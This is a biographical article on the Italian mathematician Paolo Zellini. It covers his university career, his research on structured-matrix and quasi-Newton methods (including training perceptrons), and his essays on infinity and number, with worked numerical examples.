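# Paolo Zellini, Italian mathematician and essayist on number and algorithm

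## Education, university posts and the subject he taught

Paolo Zellini (born 1946) is an Italian mathematician and essayist who taught numerical analysis at the University of Rome Tor Vergata. Numerical analysts design methods for computing approximate answers and study how much computation those methods require and how large their errors are. Readers outside mathematics know him for his essays on infinity, number and algorithms, above all *A Brief History of Infinity* (1980), an international bestseller according to his Penguin Random House author page.

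### Training and posts

The fullest account of his career is the speaker's biography in *Please Don't Delete* (2025), the University of Milano-Bicocca's announcement of his lecture in Milan on 27 November 2025. According to the biography, Zellini comes from Rome, graduated in mathematics from La Sapienza, did research in Rome, Pisa and the United States, and taught at Pisa, Udine and finally Tor Vergata. The biography includes his year of birth but no other dates. His birthplace is somewhat uncertain, since the author note on a bookseller's page for his *The Mathematics of the Gods and the Algorithms of Men* lists it as Trieste. Rome seems more likely, because the university probably got its information from him.

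Dates for his career have to come from his papers. The MaRDI portal's *Paolo Zellini*, a list of research publications that describes itself as incomplete, starts with a 1975 article in the journal *Calcolo*, published before he turned thirty and five years before his first book. *Optimal bounds for solving tridiagonal systems with preconditioning*, his 1988 paper in the *SIAM Journal on Computing*, carries the address of the Department of Mathematics and Computer Science at Udine, in north-east Italy. This is the only firm date for either of his early posts, at Pisa and Udine. A literary agency's undated note, *Paolo Zellini*, describes him as a former professor at both universities but lists Udine first, so even the order of the posts is uncertain.

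The same note is the only source for his work at the National Research Council (CNR), Italy's main public research body. According to the note, he worked at the CNR in Rome while teaching at Tor Vergata, but it doesn't include his institute, position or dates. There is equally little detail about his research in the United States.

None of these biographies gives the year he moved to Tor Vergata. The 1988 address suggests that he was still at Udine in the late 1980s. He was probably back in Rome by the first half of the 1990s, because he supervised a doctoral student from La Sapienza, Carmine Di Fiore, who defended his thesis in 1996. This evidence is weak, since a supervisor can work from another city.

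He has since retired. Milano-Bicocca describes him as emeritus professor of numerical analysis, a title that the mathematics department at Tor Vergata reserves for full professors who have left their posts. The department's rules, set out in University of Rome Tor Vergata's *Regolamento del Dipartimento di Matematica riguardo le procedure interne di richiesta*, also require at least twenty years of service and a proposal within two years of retirement. However, the rules cover award rounds from 2019/20 onwards, and none of the biographies gives the year Zellini received the title, so the rules don't establish when he retired.

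Zellini has continued to write since retiring. The digital library Torrossa lists two pieces by him from 2024, one on landscapes of nature, mathematics and the soul in a volume about the poet Giacomo Leopardi, and another whose title translates as "From the infinite to the very large finite". He had also helped found an interdepartmental centre for the study of ancient thought at Tor Vergata, and he has written regularly for the culture pages of national newspapers. According to Milano-Bicocca's biography, he acknowledges a decisive debt to Elémire Zolla, an Italian writer and scholar of mysticism.

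### What a numerical analyst does

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact instructions that turns given data into a result. Many problems from physics and engineering have solutions that no finite list of arithmetic steps can deliver exactly, such as an irrational number or a curve with infinitely many points. Numerical analysts look for algorithms that come close enough within the time and memory available on a real machine. According to lecture notes from the University of Pisa, the problems of mathematical analysis are generally continuous, unbroken like a line, while any process that computes their solutions is finite and so has to be discrete, working with separate numbers in separate steps.

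Finiteness is also the starting point for Bini (2019), in *L'Analisi Numerica*, an introduction to the field by a mathematician at Pisa. A numerical method, in Bini's definition, takes a finite set of numbers, applies a finite number of arithmetic or logical operations to them, and returns a finite set of numbers that in some form describe the solution. Every number along the way must fit a format called floating point. Such a number, unless it is zero, has the form

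±0.c₁c₂…cₙ × Bᵉ

where B is the base (ten for people, two for most computers), the c's are digits, c₁ is not zero, e is an exponent that places the point, and n, the number of digits, is fixed in advance.

A computer stores only a fixed number n of digits, which causes rounding error. Suppose a machine keeps five decimal digits and has to add 1.2345 and 0.012345. The exact sum is 1.246845, which has seven digits, so the machine stores 1.2468. Rounding can also occur before any arithmetic. One tenth has an endless expansion in base two, so a computer that receives 0.1 stores a nearby number instead, then rounds it back to 0.1 for display, so the error isn't visible.

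Errors of this size look harmless, and usually they are. They can also grow until they ruin a result. Bini's example is the number e¹⁵, where e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. One way to compute it is to add up the series

1 + x + x²/2! + x³/3! + …

with x = 15, until further terms no longer change the stored digits. Another is to put x = −15 into the series and divide 1 by the total. On paper the two methods are equivalent. On the machine, adding the terms for x = 15 gives about 3,269,017, which is correct, while the detour through −15 gives about 3,248,429, which is 0.6 per cent too low. The reason lies in the signs. With x = −15 the terms alternate between plus and minus, and the largest of them are around 335,000, yet they have to cancel down to a total of about 0.0000003. Rounding errors that are tiny beside 335,000 are not tiny beside that total.

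In this case the method is at fault and a better one cures the trouble. Ill-conditioning is a different kind of difficulty, because it belongs to the problem itself. A problem is ill-conditioned when a small change in its data produces a large change in its exact solution, whatever method one uses to find it. Two equations are enough to show it:

x + y = 2
x + 1.001y = 2

Subtracting the upper equation from the lower leaves 0.001y = 0, so y = 0 and x = 2. If the right-hand side of the lower equation is raised from 2 to 2.001, the subtraction leaves 0.001y = 0.001, so y = 1 and x = 1. Changing one number by one part in two thousand moves the solution from (2, 0) to (1, 1). Geometrically, each equation is a line, and the two lines are so nearly parallel that a slight shift of one moves their crossing point a long way.

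Mathematicians measure this sensitivity with the condition number, which bounds how many times larger the relative change in the solution can be than the relative change in the right-hand sides. For this system it is about 4,000, if the size of a pair of numbers is taken to be the larger of the two. The change just described was magnified 1,000 times, a quarter of that bound, from 0.05 per cent in the data to 50 per cent in the answer.

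Rounding can cause large errors in the solution of an ill-conditioned system. If the true right-hand side of the lower equation is 2.0004, the solution is (1.6, 0.4). A machine with four digits stores 2.000 and gets (2, 0), even if it makes no further errors. Substituting this answer back into the equations barely reveals the error, because (2, 0) satisfies the upper equation exactly and misses the lower one by only 0.0004. A machine with three digits stores 1.001 as 1.00, which makes the two equations identical, so there is no longer a unique solution. Extra digits reduce rounding errors, but they do not help if the 2.0004 came from an instrument that is accurate only to the third decimal place.

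Besides errors, the numerical analyst studies computational cost, the number of arithmetic operations and the memory that a method needs, as a function of the size of the problem. Bini compares two ways of solving a system of n linear equations in n unknowns. Cramer's rule writes each unknown as a quotient of two determinants, and expanding these row by row takes at least n! operations, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time as in the subtraction above, takes about ⅔n³. For fifty equations, Cramer's rule takes at least 3 × 10⁶⁴ operations and elimination about 83,000. At a hundred million operations a second, a computer would finish the elimination in under a thousandth of a second but would need about 10⁴⁹ years for Cramer's rule. A supercomputer five million times faster would still need more than 10⁴² years.

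Both methods are correct, and a mathematician who only wants to know that a solution exists has little reason to prefer one. But a formula is usable as a procedure only if it takes few enough operations. The complexity of a problem is the smallest number of operations any method could use to solve it, which is harder to determine than the number a particular method uses. Zellini's 1988 paper proves a bound on this minimum for systems in which each equation links only neighbouring unknowns.

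### The textbook and the students

Zellini's teaching is less well documented than his research. The biographies give his subject as numerical analysis but do not describe his courses. The best guide to how he presented the subject is *Complessità e iterazione* ("Complexity and Iteration"), a textbook he wrote with the numerical analyst Daniele Bertaccini and with Di Fiore, by then a colleague. The Turin publisher Bollati Boringhieri published it in October 2013, the date given in the University of Rome Tor Vergata's publication record *Zellini, Paolo*.

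Complexity is the counting of operations just described. Iteration means starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the same step to the latest answer to get a better one. For example, the equations 2x + y = 3 and x + 2y = 3, whose solution is (1, 1), can be rewritten as x = (3 − y)/2 and y = (3 − x)/2. Starting from the guess (0, 0) and repeatedly putting the latest values into the right-hand sides gives 1.5, 0.75, 1.125, 0.9375 and so on for both unknowns. The error halves at every step, so ten steps cut it to about a thousandth. The same method is very slow on the ill-conditioned pair x + y = 2 and x + 1.001y = 2, where it needs nearly 1,400 steps to halve the error once.

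The total computation an iterative method needs is thus the computation per step multiplied by the number of steps, and reducing one can increase the other. This is a good reason to treat complexity and iteration in one book. Iteration can also be useful when a problem has an exact formula. Bini points out that the scores in PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, are fractions that a computer could in principle work out exactly, but that approximating them step by step takes much less computation.

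The jacket text of *Complessità e iterazione*, a book about matrices, traces the subject to Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann, two founders of modern computing. Around 1950 they observed that digital machines need "purely arithmetical procedures" in place of the original mathematical models, and that the volume of calculation limits every method to what an automatic process can do in the available time and space. The text then moves to the practical question of how to solve large problems in fluid dynamics, image processing, machine learning and web search, and to the broader question of what can be automated in general.

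Bertaccini and colleagues' technical answer relies on matrices (rectangular tables of numbers, such as the coefficients of a system of equations) with a structure that can be exploited. A sparse matrix consists mostly of zeros. Other matrices have entries that follow a pattern, and for some of these there are fast transforms, algorithms that multiply by the matrix in far fewer operations than the ordinary row-by-column rule. The structure may come from the model, or the analyst may add it to speed up the calculation.

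The jacket copy is promotional and can't show what happened in Zellini's lectures, but its historical framing fits what he says elsewhere. In the abstract of his 2025 lecture at Milano-Bicocca, he traces the origins further back, presenting automatic computation and the study of procedures for large problems as a consequence of the philosophy of infinity at the end of the nineteenth century, where few numerical analysts would begin the history of their subject.

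Zellini's influence as a teacher is easiest to follow through Carmine Di Fiore. According to the University of Rome Tor Vergata's staff page *Carmine Di Fiore*, he graduated from La Sapienza in 1990 and wrote his doctoral thesis under Zellini. He joined Tor Vergata as a researcher in March 2000, became associate professor in October 2004, and has taught numerical mathematics to students of mathematics, computer science, media technology and civil engineering. Since 2010 he has organised a summer school on matrix methods with Eugene Tyrtyshnikov of the Russian Academy of Sciences, under an agreement between Tor Vergata and Moscow's Lomonosov University.

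Two of Di Fiore's doctoral students, Francesco Tudisco and Stefano Cipolla, also published with Zellini, so a 2015 paper on minimisation has three academic generations among its authors. Zellini and his student Di Fiore wrote together from 1995 to 2020. Di Fiore sorts his own articles under three headings: formulas that break a matrix into simpler pieces, ways of transforming a linear system so that iteration converges faster, and algorithms for minimising a function of very many variables.

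## Research on fast matrix methods and neural networks, 1975 to 2020

Most of Zellini's research papers deal with how much computation can be saved when the entries of a matrix follow a pattern. An n by n matrix without any pattern has n² independent entries, and multiplying it by a vector takes n² multiplications. A patterned matrix may have only n independent entries, so it should need less work, but a method for doing this has to be found. In *On the Best Least Squares Fit to a Matrix and Its Applications*, Di Fiore, Fanelli and Zellini (2006) describe as simple their general strategy of turning a problem about poorly structured matrices into one about highly structured matrices, so that the main remaining computation is a small number of fast transforms.

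Zellini's interest in matrices goes back to his 1975 article in *Calcolo*, which the MaRDI portal's *Paolo Zellini* page lists under a title that translates as "Properties of some matrices and their use in differential problems".

### Circulant matrices

Zellini's papers *On some properties of circulant matrices* (1979) and *On some theorems on circulant matrices* (1981) concern one of the simplest patterns. In a circulant matrix, every row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry coming round to the front. The first row therefore fixes all the others. If it is (3, 1, 0, 1), the matrix C is

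3 1 0 1  
1 3 1 0  
0 1 3 1  
1 0 1 3

The matrix P with first row (0, 1, 0, 0) helps explain why working with circulants takes little computation. Multiplying a vector by P moves every entry up one place and the top entry to the bottom. Any circulant is a combination of powers of P, according to *Circulant matrix* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. Here C = 3I + P + P³, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

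Four numbers ω satisfy ω⁴ = 1, namely 1, i, −1 and −i, where i is the square root of −1. For each of them, multiplying the vector (1, ω, ω², ω³) by P gives (ω, ω², ω³, 1), which is ω times the original vector. A vector that a matrix only rescales is an eigenvector, and the scale factor is its eigenvalue. P³ rescales the same vector by ω³, so C rescales it by 3 + ω + ω³. The eigenvalues of C are therefore 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 for ω = 1, 3 + i − i = 3 for ω = i, 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 for ω = −1, and 3 − i + i = 3 for ω = −i.

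All 4 by 4 circulants have the same eigenvectors, whatever their first row, and differ only in their eigenvalues. The Fourier matrix F has these eigenvectors as its columns, each divided by 2 to give it length 1. It diagonalises C, so C = FDF*, where D has 5, 3, 1 and 3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and F* is the inverse of F. Multiplying a vector by F* splits it into eigenvectors, D rescales each part, and F recombines them. For example, (2, 0, 2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 5, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. C therefore turns it into 5 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (6, 4, 6, 4), which matches the row-by-column rule.

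This saves work only if there is a quick way to multiply by F, which has n² entries, none of them zero. The fast Fourier transform provides one. Di Fiore (2010), in *Rome-Moscow school of Matrix Methods and Applied Linear Algebra*, derives it by splitting the vector into its odd-numbered and even-numbered entries, transforming each half separately, and combining the results in a number of operations proportional to n. Each half is split again in the same way, for log₂ n rounds, so the total grows like n log₂ n instead of n². Ignoring constant factors, that is 8 operations instead of 16 for n = 4, and about 2 × 10⁷ instead of 10¹² for n = 1,000,000, or 50,000 times fewer. Solving a system of equations with a circulant matrix takes about as many operations as multiplying by one, because the only change is to divide by the eigenvalues instead of multiplying by them.

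In the same year as the first circulant paper, Zellini asked about minimum cost directly. Zellini (1979), in *On the optimal computation of a set of symmetric and persymmetric bilinear forms*, considers matrices that are symmetric about both diagonals. The smallest example already shows that such a pattern can save multiplications. Multiplying the matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, a) by the vector (x, y) means computing ax + by and bx + ay, which looks like four multiplications. Two are enough: half the sum of (a + b)(x + y) and (a − b)(x − y) is ax + by, and half their difference is bx + ay. (Halving does not count, because it multiplies by a fixed number.)

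### Tridiagonal systems and displacement formulas

In 1988 Zellini found the exact minimum number of multiplications and divisions needed to solve a tridiagonal system. The equations of such a system link only neighbouring unknowns, so its matrix has nonzero entries only on the main diagonal and the two diagonals beside it. Tridiagonal systems arise, for instance, when one replaces the differential equation −u″ = f with equations for the values of u at evenly spaced points. According to *Optimal bounds for solving tridiagonal systems with preconditioning*, solving a system of n equations takes at least 3n − 2 multiplications and divisions. The bound applies to any fixed list of arithmetic instructions that never divides by a number from the right-hand side, and it does not count multiplications by constants.

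Gaussian elimination reaches this minimum if one does the work that involves only the matrix in advance and doesn't count it. The method then takes n − 1 multiplications on the way down through the equations, and n divisions and n − 1 multiplications on the way back up, for a total of 3n − 2, or 2,998 for a thousand unknowns. A tridiagonal matrix can have nonzero entries in the same number of places, so, roughly speaking, any method must use each entry at least once. When a method reaches a lower bound of this kind, numerical analysts can stop looking for one that needs fewer multiplications and divisions.

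In the 1990s Zellini worked with Di Fiore and R. Bevilacqua on matrices whose structure is less obvious. A Toeplitz matrix has equal entries along each diagonal, without the wrap-around of a circulant. It can sit inside a circulant of twice its size, so multiplying by it also takes about n log n operations. Its inverse is usually not Toeplitz, which seems to rule out the same saving when solving a system. Displacement formulas get round this. One picks a simple matrix X and computes AX − XA, which is zero if A and X commute, that is, if the order of multiplication does not matter. If the difference is a sum of only a few products of a column and a row, those few vectors, together with one column of A, are enough to rebuild A from matrices that are cheap to multiply by. For the inverse of a Toeplitz matrix T, a classic formula reads

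T⁻¹ = L₁U₁ + L₂U₂

where all four matrices on the right are triangular and Toeplitz. Once these are known, each new right-hand side costs about n log n operations. Di Fiore and Zellini's papers developed decompositions that use other matrix algebras, families of matrices closed under addition and multiplication. The circulants are one such algebra. Bevilacqua and Zellini (1996), in *Structure of Algebras of Commutative Matrices*, studied commutative families built from matrices of zeros and ones, and showed that a great number of them come down to two basic algebras.

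### The nearest matrix in an algebra

All these methods need a matrix that has structure to begin with, and in many applications it has none. One can then replace it with the structured matrix that lies nearest to it. "Nearest" here means that the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries is as small as possible. For circulants the recipe is to average along each diagonal, wrapping round at the edge. Take the matrix A with rows

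4 1 0  
1 2 1  
0 1 3

The main diagonal averages 3. Each of the two wrapped diagonals contains 1, 1 and 0, so it averages 2/3. The nearest circulant therefore has first row (3, 2/3, 2/3). Its eigenvalues are about 4.33, 2.33 and 2.33, all within the range of A's, which are about 4.53, 3.35 and 1.12. The eigenvalues of the nearest matrix stay within the original's range for every symmetric matrix and every algebra that a fixed transform like F diagonalises. So if all the eigenvalues of the original are positive, those of its replacement are too, and methods for finding a minimum depend on this property.

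Di Fiore and Zellini first used nearest matrices for preconditioning, in which one multiplies a system of equations by the inverse of an easy matrix resembling the original so that iteration takes fewer steps. Di Fiore and colleagues trace this research to a single graph. It showed the error in approximating a 3 by 3 symmetric Toeplitz matrix from a family of algebras, each labelled by a number p. The squared error is proportional to

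(10p² + 4p + 4) / (9(p² + p + 1))

The value p = −½ corresponds to the Hartley algebra, whose transform is a relative of Fourier's that uses only real numbers. Other researchers had already shown that this algebra could make a good preconditioner. Its error is 2/3, but the error reaches its minimum of 4/9 at p = 0, so Zellini and his coauthors went on to study the algebra at p = 0 and its relatives.

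### Training perceptrons, 1999 to 2007

Zellini's group came to neural networks through preconditioning. A multilayer perceptron, an early and still basic kind of neural network, consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training means choosing the weights that bring the network's outputs as close as possible to the desired ones on a set of examples. The function f to be minimised is the total error, and its variables are all the weights. The publication list of the University of Rome Tor Vergata has four papers by Zellini on training these networks, published between 1999 and 2004 and all written with Di Fiore and Stefano Fanelli, a colleague in the mathematics department.

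They started from the quasi-Newton method, which repeats a step described in NEOS Guide's online introduction, *Quasi-Newton Methods*. At the current point, the method computes the gradient g, the list of slopes of f in each variable. It also keeps a matrix B that approximates the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which records how the slopes change. Solving Bd = −g gives a direction d, and a search along d determines how far to move.

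The matrix matters because the downhill direction given by the gradient alone can point well away from the minimum. Suppose there are two weights and the error is f = ½w₁² + 50w₂², which is smallest at (0, 0). At the point (10, 1) the gradient is (10, 100), so going straight downhill changes mainly w₂, although w₁ is ten times further from zero. The true Hessian has 1 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With this matrix as B, the direction is (−10, −1), which leads directly to the minimum.

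Computing the true Hessian is often too expensive, so the BFGS method (the initials of Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno) builds up an approximation from the gradients. If s is the step just taken and y is the change in the gradient, the update is

B′ = B − (B s sᵀ B)/(sᵀ B s) + (y yᵀ)/(yᵀ s)

where ᵀ turns a column into a row. The first fraction takes away what B predicted about the curvature along s, and the second puts in what the gradients revealed. The new matrix satisfies B′s = y, the secant equation, so it would have predicted the latest change correctly.

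In the example, B starts as the identity, and the first step is 0.01 times the downhill direction. Then s = (−0.1, −1) and y = (−0.1, −100), and the formula gives a B′ with about 0.990 and 100.000 on the diagonal and 0.001 off it, which is close to the true Hessian after a single update. The next full step goes from (9.9, 0) to about (−0.098, 0.0001). Plain descent with the factor 0.01 would need about 460 steps to get as close to the minimum.

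BFGS becomes impractical when there are many weights. A million weights give B 10¹² entries, about 8 terabytes at eight bytes each, and the work per step grows like n² as well. Di Fiore, Fanelli and Zellini, in *Matrix Algebras in Quasi-Newtonian Algorithms for Optimal Learning in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, their first paper on the subject, replaced B before each update with its nearest member in an algebra such as the circulants. They named the resulting methods LQN. The algebra's eigenvectors never change, so the computer only has to store the eigenvalues z₁, …, zₙ, a vector of 10⁶ numbers, along with a few other vectors of the same length. If ŝ and ŷ are the transforms of s and y, the BFGS update followed by a return to the algebra becomes

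zᵢ′ = zᵢ − zᵢ²|ŝᵢ|² / (z₁|ŝ₁|² + … + zₙ|ŝₙ|²) + |ŷᵢ|² / (yᵀs)

The method does not need to form the full matrix. Each step takes two fast transforms and a number of other operations proportional to n, so the number of operations per step grows like n log n.

Their experiment compared LQN with OSSV, a version of a method that Roberto Battiti had proposed for neural networks. OSSV replaces B with the identity matrix before every update, so it retains information only from the latest step. This reduces the number of operations per step to a multiple of n, but training can take many more steps. LQN was a compromise between OSSV and BFGS, which keeps the whole matrix.

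Di Fiore and colleagues compared OSSV with four LQN methods, each based on a different transform, on four small problems. One was XOR, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In another, a network with eight inputs and three outputs had to learn three functions from 50 random points. In the other two, a network with one input and one output had to reproduce a curve, which was made of sines in one problem and was the parabola 3.95u(1 − u) in the other. The table gives the number of steps each method took to reach the smallest error tested.

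| Problem | Error below | OSSV | Hartley | Skew-Hartley | Sine | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 10⁻⁶ | 90 | 51 | 68 | 200 | 62 |
| Three functions | 10⁻⁵ | 7,038 | 8,551 | 6,041 | 6,223 | 7,533 |
| Sine curve | 10⁻⁶ | 5,840 | 2,826 | 2,686 | 5,111 | 5,523 |
| Parabola | 10⁻⁶ | 50 | 53 | 502 | 1,041 | 43 |

On XOR, the Hartley version needed 41 steps to bring the error below 10⁻³, while OSSV needed 84. But no transform needed the fewest steps on every problem, and on the parabola two of them needed ten to twenty times as many as OSSV. The figures count steps rather than time, and an LQN step takes more computation than an OSSV step. The largest of these networks had fewer than 200 weights, so full BFGS would have been easy to run, yet there are no results for it. Di Fiore and colleagues called the experiments preliminary. They show that the method works, but give little evidence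 of how it performs on networks large enough to need it.

Di Fiore, Fanelli and colleagues then proved global convergence under suitable assumptions in *Matrix algebras in Quasi-Newton methods for unconstrained minimization* (2003). Roughly, this means that the method can start from any point and bring the gradient as close to zero as one likes. Proofs of this kind usually assume that the function being minimized is convex, or bowl-shaped, but the error function of a perceptron generally is not. The group published a paper on nonconvex functions in 2007.

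This work belongs to an earlier period of neural network research. Developers of today's large networks mostly use simpler methods such as Adam, which estimate the gradient from small batches of examples and keep one or two running averages per weight instead of a matrix.

### Adaptive methods, 2015 to 2020

If the algebra stays the same at every step, the approximation can be poor, because even the nearest circulant to a matrix can be far from it. In *Low-complexity minimization algorithms* (2005), Di Fiore, Fanelli and Zellini proposed choosing a new algebra at each step to fit the Hessian better. The difficulty was to keep the computation low and still prove that the method converges.

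The next direction can be chosen either from the updated matrix B′, which satisfies the secant equation, or from its nearest matrix in the algebra, which generally does not. The secant version had done better in experiments, but its convergence was harder to prove. In the slides *Costruzione di metodi di minimizzazione convergenti di tipo Broyden*, Iori traces the convergence proofs from Powell's 1976 result for BFGS to the non-secant version in 2003 and the secant version in 2015. Cipolla, Di Fiore and colleagues gave the 2015 proof in *Adaptive matrix algebras in unconstrained minimization*.

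Cipolla, Di Fiore and Zellini (2019) give a clearer condition for convergence in *A variation of Broyden Class methods using Householder adaptive transforms*. They show that for convex functions it is enough if the replacement matrix and B give the same result when multiplied by the latest step s. The nearest matrix to B in a fixed algebra rarely meets this condition, but one can build an algebra in which it does. Two of the algebra's eigenvectors have to be particular combinations of s and Bs, and the rest are free. A product of two Householder reflections provides these eigenvectors. Each reflection mirrors vectors in a plane (or its equivalent in higher dimensions) and can be stored as a single vector. After every step the algorithm builds two new reflections, computes the eigenvalues of the nearest matrix in the new algebra, and applies the BFGS update to that matrix.

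Each step now takes about 70n multiplications, without the logarithmic factor, and the method stores 15 vectors. A second version adds a third reflection and needs about 120n multiplications per step and 17 vectors. On a quadratic function, with an exact search along each direction, this version follows the same path as BFGS and finishes in at most n steps. For a million variables, the 17 vectors contain 17 million numbers, while the full matrix has 10¹² entries.

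By this time the usual choice for large problems was L-BFGS, which keeps only the last M pairs of steps and gradient changes. It needs 2M + 2 vectors, which is 12 for M = 5 and 62 for M = 30. The adaptive methods instead keep approximate information from every earlier step.

Cipolla and colleagues ran two comparisons, neither of which involved training a neural network. For the first, they chose 14 standard problems on which L-BFGS does badly, with 500 to 20,000 variables. Two older LQN methods with fixed algebras performed better than the new methods on these problems. The second comparison used images of handwritten digits. For each digit from 0 to 9, the task was to approximate a large table of pixels by the product of two thin matrices, with between 107,000 and 246,000 unknowns. The three-reflection version always reached the required accuracy within the step limit, whereas the performance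 of L-BFGS changed drastically when the thin matrices doubled in width. In its basic form, the new method was not reliably more efficient than L-BFGS with M = 5. Multiplying the replacement matrix by a suitable factor at each step, to correct its tendency to overestimate curvature, made the method much more efficient on these problems.

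## Books on infinity and number, 1980 to 2010

Zellini published his first essay for general readers, *Breve storia dell'infinito* (*A Brief History of Infinity*), in 1980, between his two papers on circulant matrices. Three more followed over the next thirty years: *La ribellione del numero* ("The Revolt of Number"), *Gnomon* and *Numero e logos*. They cover Greek philosophy, theology, myth and ritual, but they share a problem with numerical analysis, which is how people deal with the infinite when they can carry out only finitely many steps.

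### *Breve storia dell'infinito*

The book opens with an attack on infinity by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. In his essay "Avatars of the Tortoise", Borges says infinity corrupts and confuses all other concepts, and he considers it worse than evil, which affects only ethics. The literary critic Barrenechea points out that infinity also attracted Borges, so much that he once planned to write its history as a companion to his *History of Eternity*. Zellini's title recalls that planned book, which Borges never wrote.

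Part of an infinite collection can have as many members as the whole, which is impossible in a finite collection. A 2018 column on Borges in Letras Libres compares the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … with the even numbers 2, 4, 6, … Each whole number n has exactly one partner, 2n, and no number is left over on either side. So there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, even though the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers.

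Aristotle avoided the difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of infinity. Potential infinity is a process that can always continue. Revista de la Universidad de México (2005) gives the example of counting, where one can always go on to the next number but has counted only finitely many at any moment. Actual infinity is an infinite whole taken as complete, such as all the whole numbers. Aristotle accepted the first kind and rejected the second. Many Greeks shared his distrust. Their word for the infinite, *apeiron*, means "without limit" and suggested something shapeless. A Pythagorean table of opposites listed limit with good and the unlimited with evil.

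The tortoise in Borges's title comes from a paradox of Zeno of Elea. Achilles runs ten times as fast as a tortoise that starts 100 metres ahead. When he has covered the 100 metres, the tortoise is 10 metres ahead, when he has covered those it is 1 metre ahead, and so on. He has to complete an endless series of stages, so it seems that he can never catch up. A modern mathematician adds the distances,

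100 + 10 + 1 + 0.1 + … = 1000/9 ≈ 111.1 metres,

and concludes that he catches the tortoise there. Aristotle's answer was that nobody has marked the stages off on the track. One can divide the distance as often as one likes, but the division is only potential, and Achilles doesn't have to carry it out in order to run.

The infinitely many stages fit into a finite stretch of track, crowding closer together as they approach the meeting point. The novelist Italo Calvino, in *Lezioni americane*, saw a similar reversal in the book as a whole. According to Calvino, Zellini reviews all the arguments about infinity and ends by dissolving its extension into the density of the infinitely small.

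World of Books, a bookseller, lists Zeno among the topics in its description of the English edition, *A Brief History of Infinity*. It also lists the difference between true and false infinity, which readers of philosophy know best from Hegel. False infinity merely keeps adding one more, while true infinity is complete in itself. Theologians had long needed a similar distinction to separate God from a very large world. Just before he mentions Zellini, Calvino gives the Renaissance philosopher Giordano Bruno's version. Bruno's universe is infinite and contains innumerable worlds, but it isn't "totally infinite", because each world is finite. God is totally infinite because he is wholly present in every part.

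In the late nineteenth century the German mathematician Georg Cantor dropped Aristotle's ban and treated infinite collections as finished objects. He said that two of them have the same size if their members can be paired off. By this definition there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. This is no longer a paradox, because an infinite collection, unlike a finite one, can be the same size as a part of itself. Cantor also proved that some infinite collections are larger than others.

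When computing, a numerical analyst works with potential rather than actual infinity, as Aristotle did. An iterative method can always take another step, but the computer always stops after finitely many. Zellini has kept returning to the boundary between the two kinds of infinity, most directly in a 2017 article whose title translates as "Finite, infinite, very large finite".

### *La ribellione del numero* and *Gnomon*

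*La ribellione del numero*, which bibliographies usually date to 1985, has attracted less attention abroad than the book on infinity. Salcido Macías reviewed the Spanish translation for the Mexican journal *Estudios* in *PAOLO ZELLINI, La rebelión del número*. The "revolt" is probably the crisis that followed Cantor's work, when collections that mathematicians themselves had defined began to produce contradictions. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then by definition it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Mathematicians therefore had to restrict how they formed sets.

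*Gnomon* has the subtitle "An inquiry into number", and the listing in Maremagnum's *Gnomon. Una indagine sul numero* gives it the date 1999 and 490 pages. A gnomon is the piece which, added to a figure, yields a larger figure of the same shape. Greek mathematicians studied it with pebbles. Nine pebbles make a square of side 3, and seven more, laid along two sides and round the corner, make a square of side 4:

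● ● ● ○  
● ● ● ○  
● ● ● ○  
○ ○ ○ ○

So 9 + 7 = 16. To enlarge a square of side n, one needs n pebbles for each of the two sides and one for the corner, which gives

n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)²

Starting from a single pebble, the gnomons added to each square to make the next are the odd numbers 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on, so the sum of the first n odd numbers is always n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. Sometimes the gnomon is also a square. Adding 9 to 16 gives 25, or 4² + 3² = 5², so 3, 4 and 5 are the sides of a right-angled triangle. Similarly, adding 25 to 144 gives 169, or 12² + 5² = 13².

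Zellini is interested in Aristotle's remark that a square grows when one puts a gnomon round it but doesn't become a different kind of thing. He took the subject up again in his 2016 book *La matematica degli dei e gli algoritmi degli uomini*. On Il Libraio's page about the book, the publisher describes the problem as how something can grow in size and remain the same, and compares it with asking what stays the same in a thing that undergoes metamorphosis.

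Zellini refers back to *Gnomon* in a note on the number five in *Número y «logos»* (2018), the Spanish edition of *Numero e logos*. Nicomachus of Gerasa, a Greek mathematician of the second century, counted five among the numbers that return to themselves, because its powers (5, 25, 125 and so on) all end in five. (The same is true in Greek numerals, where 5 is ε, 25 is κε and 125 is ρκε.) Plutarch noticed the same property and connected it with Apollo and Dionysus as one god, who appears by turns as the identical and the unequal. For these writers, the arithmetic also expressed how something divine can change and stay itself.

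The connection with ritual is more practical for altars. In the Vedic religion of ancient India, priests' manuals set the area of the first fire altar, often shaped like a bird, at 7½ square units. Each time the priests rebuilt it, they had to add one square unit and keep the same shape. Going from 7½ to 8½ means multiplying every length by the square root of 8.5/7.5, or about 1.065. Lengthening each side by the same fixed amount would distort the bird. Following this religious rule required geometry, which in turn required a way to calculate square roots.

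The gnomon supplies one. Suppose a square has an area of 529 and one wants its side. A square of side 20 takes up 400, which leaves 129 for the gnomon. The gnomon consists of two strips, each 20 long and h wide, and a corner of h by h, so

40h + h² = 129

and h = 3, which makes the side 23. When the numbers are less convenient, one can ignore the small corner at first. That gives h = 129/40 = 3.225 and a side of 23.225, which is slightly too long. Repeating the step from there gives 23.0011, and once more gives a value within a ten-millionth of 23. This is Newton's method applied to square roots, and it is an iteration of the kind Zellini taught.

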